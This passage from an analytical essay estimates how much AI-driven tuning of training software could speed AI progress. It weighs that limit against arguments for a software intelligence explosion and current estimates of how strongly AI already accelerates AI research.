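If a = 2, the threshold is 37 per cent. Llama 3.1 405B trained at 41 per cent, so its percentage growth would slow from the first day.

### Weak and strong self-improvement

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 2015 distinction between weak and strong self-improvement, as summarised in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), fits this model. Weak self-improvement makes a system perform better within a fixed framework and always runs into diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement makes the system better at improving itself and might therefore continue without limit.

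Tuning a fixed training procedure is weak self-improvement because it works within a fixed framework, the rules of the procedure. An agent such as InfraRSI can get somewhat better at searching by learning from earlier searches, but this doesn't raise the limit on how much the training program can improve. Even an agent capable of strong self-improvement would reach the same limit if it could only tune.

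Zhang and colleagues believe that no deployed system has convincingly shown strong self-improvement. They note that a language model that repeatedly criticises and revises its own answers stops improving after a few rounds, and that agents able to rewrite their own code still need outside tests to check whether a change helped. Tuning is a favourable case because a timer and a loss test can check this quickly. Cunningham and colleagues likewise expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making models run faster, than with work that takes many, such as designing new architectures. AI may therefore make its fastest progress in systems tuning, where the total possible gain is smallest.

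The likely result has been called a growth spurt. By Amdahl's law, the gains shrink as the part AI can improve takes up a smaller share of the total time, and progress then stalls until AI can improve the other parts too.

People also disagree about what recursive self-improvement means. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill explain in a note for METR that some use the term for any feedback in which a model's capabilities help produce better models, while others reserve it for feedback that needs no people or that makes progress faster than exponential. AlphaEvolve's 1 per cent saving in Gemini's training time already counts under the loosest definition, but tuning alone could meet the strictest only for a short time, early in the tuning of inefficient code.

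### Dettmers and Fu on the room that remains

Many systems run well below 40 per cent of peak speed, which raises the limit on how much tuning can speed them up. Dan Fu used this point in a public disagreement with Tim Dettmers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most of the work people can.

Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, published *Why AGI Will Not Happen* in December 2025. In a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025), he complains that people discuss superintelligence and scaling as abstract ideas and forget that "computation is physical". He also appeared on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026). According to the episode's description, he thinks GPUs will no longer improve meaningfully, partly because of the von Neumann bottleneck, the delay caused by a processor having to fetch its data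 from a separate memory.

Fu, who leads work on kernels at the cloud company Together AI and has worked on FlashAttention, replied with *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training runs like DeepSeek-V3's often reach only about 20 per cent MFU, and that inference, the running of finished models, is often in single digits. He expects the next order of magnitude in performance to come from better co-design of software and hardware. He also argues that today's models show what older chips could do, because the largest clusters of new chips have yet to produce models.

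If a training run uses 20 per cent of the chip's peak speed, perfect utilisation would make it five times as fast. DeepSeek-V3's figure is low because it is measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, and the same run reached 44 per cent of the 16-bit peak. A tenfold speedup would need a further doubling, which 4-bit arithmetic on a GB200 could supply only if the whole run used 4-bit numbers at peak speed. Even then, the tenfold gain would equal about 17 months of growth in training compute, at a rate of fivefold a year.

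The limit for inference is harder to estimate. At 5 per cent MFU, the achievable gain is less than the 20-fold that full utilization would give, because memory bandwidth often limits text generation. Inference still matters for recursive self-improvement because AI agents that do research run on it. If inference became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many agents.

Dettmers writes in *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) that he left efficiency research in August 2024, partly because work on number formats and other efficiency methods had reached diminishing returns. Nvidia has since trained a 550-billion-parameter model mostly in 4 bits, so at least one sizeable gain was still to come.

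The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest. Physical limits can cap the speed of future chips even while current software wastes much of existing chips' speed. At the recent pace of growth, the room for improvement Fu describes would postpone Dettmers's limit by a year or two. But a cap on arithmetic per second can't by itself rule out AGI, because it doesn't determine how much arithmetic AGI would need, and better algorithms have been reducing the amount needed for a given level of performance.

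### Experiments, larger models and new chips

Faster training also lets researchers run more experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If tuning made every experiment 1.8 times as fast, researchers could run 1.8 times as many on the same chips and might find algorithms that need less arithmetic. The total benefit could then exceed the 1.8-fold limit, but any gain beyond that limit would come from changing the training procedure. In the economic model that Cunningham and colleagues start from, a one-time increase in research speeds up progress only temporarily, because new ideas become harder to find.

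A developer could instead use the speedup to train a larger model. With 1.8 times as much arithmetic in the same time, it could train a model with about a third more weights on about a third more text. The larger model might have an important new ability, but the developer would probably have reached that size within months by buying more chips.

Software that lets more devices work together can have a much larger effect. Suppose a developer owns 16,384 GPUs but its software can use only 2,048 of them, at 40 per cent of peak. Utilisation across all the GPUs is then 5 per cent. Software that kept all of them running at 40 per cent would give an eightfold gain and might make a much larger model feasible. This gain is still within the limit, which is 20-fold for a cluster at 5 per cent utilisation. If the new model then finds better algorithms, further gains can follow, but they would not come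 from tuning alone.

AI could also design better chips and networks. Faster links would raise the utilisation that a run can reach, and faster chips would raise P, which isn't capped at 1 as utilisation is. But these gains require new hardware, so they don't refute the argument about tuning alone. They would also be delayed, since someone has to manufacture and install the new chips first.

### The case for a software explosion

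In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good predicted that a machine cleverer than any person would design still better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that AI could accelerate its own progress without any new chips. They are responding to many sceptics' objection that making better chips takes too long. They define software as almost everything except the hardware, including model designs, training methods, data, and the programs that let a model use tools, so systems tuning is a small part of it.

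Their scenario begins when AI can do all the work of AI researchers. They expect that developers could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress would speed up at once. Whether it then kept accelerating depends on two opposing effects. Each doubling of software efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, but each further improvement is harder to find. If doubling the research effort more than doubles software efficiency, each doubling comes sooner than the one before, but if it yields less, progress slows down.

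To find out which effect is stronger, Eth and Davidson compare past software progress with growth in the number of researchers. They list several estimates of how long efficiency took to double:

| Area | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| running image-recognition models, 2012 to 2017 | 15 months |
| training image-recognition models, 2012 to 2019 | 16 months |
| training language models, 2012 to 2023 | about 8 months |
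| tokens per dollar for equally good language models, since late 2021 | about 3.6 months |

The last estimate includes the effects of cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, and the one before it leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The paper estimates a doubling time of about six months, or fourfold growth a year, and concludes that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown.

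The result is sensitive to that rate. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. If staff tripled each year while efficiency quadrupled, each doubling of staff brought 1.26 doublings of efficiency, enough for an explosion. If efficiency grew only 2.5-fold a year, the rate that Cunningham and colleagues take from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues for the largest models, each doubling of staff brought 0.83 doublings, which is too few. Progress in other fields has been mixed. In a survey of algorithms of all kinds that Eth and Davidson cite, almost half of the families barely improved over several decades, while about a quarter doubled their efficiency in under a year.

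The usual objection is that AI research needs experiments, which need chips, so a thousand times as many AI researchers would still have to share the same number of GPUs. Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed cluster can run more of them over time. How far this helps depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate this in 2025 from changes in the relative price of researchers and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues describe the results as inconclusive.

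Training time raises a similar problem, since each new generation of models can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect better algorithms to shorten those runs too. But if an algorithm halves the arithmetic, a developer has to choose between training an equally good model in half the time and training a better model in the same time.

The most serious difficulty may be that many algorithms help only at large scale. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version:

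capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further doesn't increase capability until T grows. The experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues support a milder version of this limit, because the transformer's advantage grew with compute. If future algorithms behave the same way, a software explosion on fixed chips could stall even while AI systems kept finding better algorithms.

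### How far each route could go

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation that also published Eth and Davidson's report, estimates the total room for improvement on each route. Next to its figures, the room in utilisation is tiny:

| What improves | Estimated room for improvement |
|---|---|
| utilisation, starting from 40 per cent | 2.5-fold |
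| energy efficiency of chips, with current technology | about 200-fold |
| number of chips, using energy available on Earth | about 300,000-fold |
| energy efficiency of chips, at the physical limit for ordinary computing | about 3 million-fold |
| software | about a trillion-fold |

Forethought bases its software estimate on the human brain. It assumes that a person's lifetime learning takes about 10²⁴ FLOP and that training GPT-6, which didn't exist at the time, would take 10²⁹ FLOP. It got the GPT-6 figure by assuming that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If each of GPT-6's operations were as useful as one of the brain's, a human would learn 100,000 times as efficiently as GPT-6, so software could improve by at least five orders of magnitude.

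Forethought then adds four to ten orders of magnitude for going beyond the brain, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. It takes this range from separate work by Davidson and Houlden. The total is nine to fifteen orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of twelve.

Each step is weak. If GPT-6 needed 10²⁷ FLOP instead of 10²⁹, the first part would shrink from five orders of magnitude to three. The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP for the brain also leaves out the structure it begins with, which evolution shaped over millions of generations. The second part alone spans a factor of a million. Physical limits show only how far progress could go, and researchers may never find most of the possible improvements. Forethought labels the essay a rough research note and says that progress could slow long before reaching any of these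 limits.

Better utilisation accounts for little of the room for software to improve, even if Forethought's estimate of that room is far too high. If the estimate were too high by a factor of 100 million, software could still improve 10,000-fold. None of that improvement would come from systems tuning, because Forethought compares the FLOP that a model and a brain need, and utilisation affects only how fast a chip performs them.

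### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether AI already improves AI research enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find still better algorithms. The acceleration sustains itself if

return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1

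For the first term, they divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. Both grew about threefold a year, so the term is 1. They estimate the third term at 6.5 from how capability, measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, rises with training compute. The index combines results from many benchmarks. The product exceeds 1 if a model that scores one point higher makes research more than about 15 per cent more productive (1/6.5 is about 0.15). Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

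The actual gain seems to be smaller. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Anthropic's first coding agent in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly ninefold productivity gain over that period. Anthropic's staff reported in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2 to 4 per cent per point.

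The threshold is uncertain too. It depends on how fast algorithms have been improving, and the paper lists widely different estimates. Keeping the other values fixed, they give:

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

At the highest estimate, 9 per cent would already be enough. But that estimate covers improvements to the whole process of building a model, and it is more recent than the threefold estimate, so it may need to be paired with faster growth in research effort. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting that growth would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

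The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. But they also cite evidence that agents working alone on optimisation soon reach diminishing returns, and they expect shortages of chips, electricity, money or data could slow the process. In their METR note, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose. They don't find the evidence for any of these obstacles overwhelming, so they say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

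Even feedback below the threshold would enlarge a one-time gain from tuning. At 9 per cent a point, the product of the three terms is about 0.6. A 1 per cent increase in training compute would eventually bring another 0.6 per cent through better algorithms, which would bring another 0.36 per cent, and so on, for a total of 2.5 per cent. If developers spent a 1.8-fold gain from tuning on larger training runs, the result would eventually be worth about four times as much compute. Measured in doublings, more than half of that growth would come from new algorithms. If the product rose above 1, the series would have no finite total, and progress would accelerate whether or not anyone had tuned the training code.
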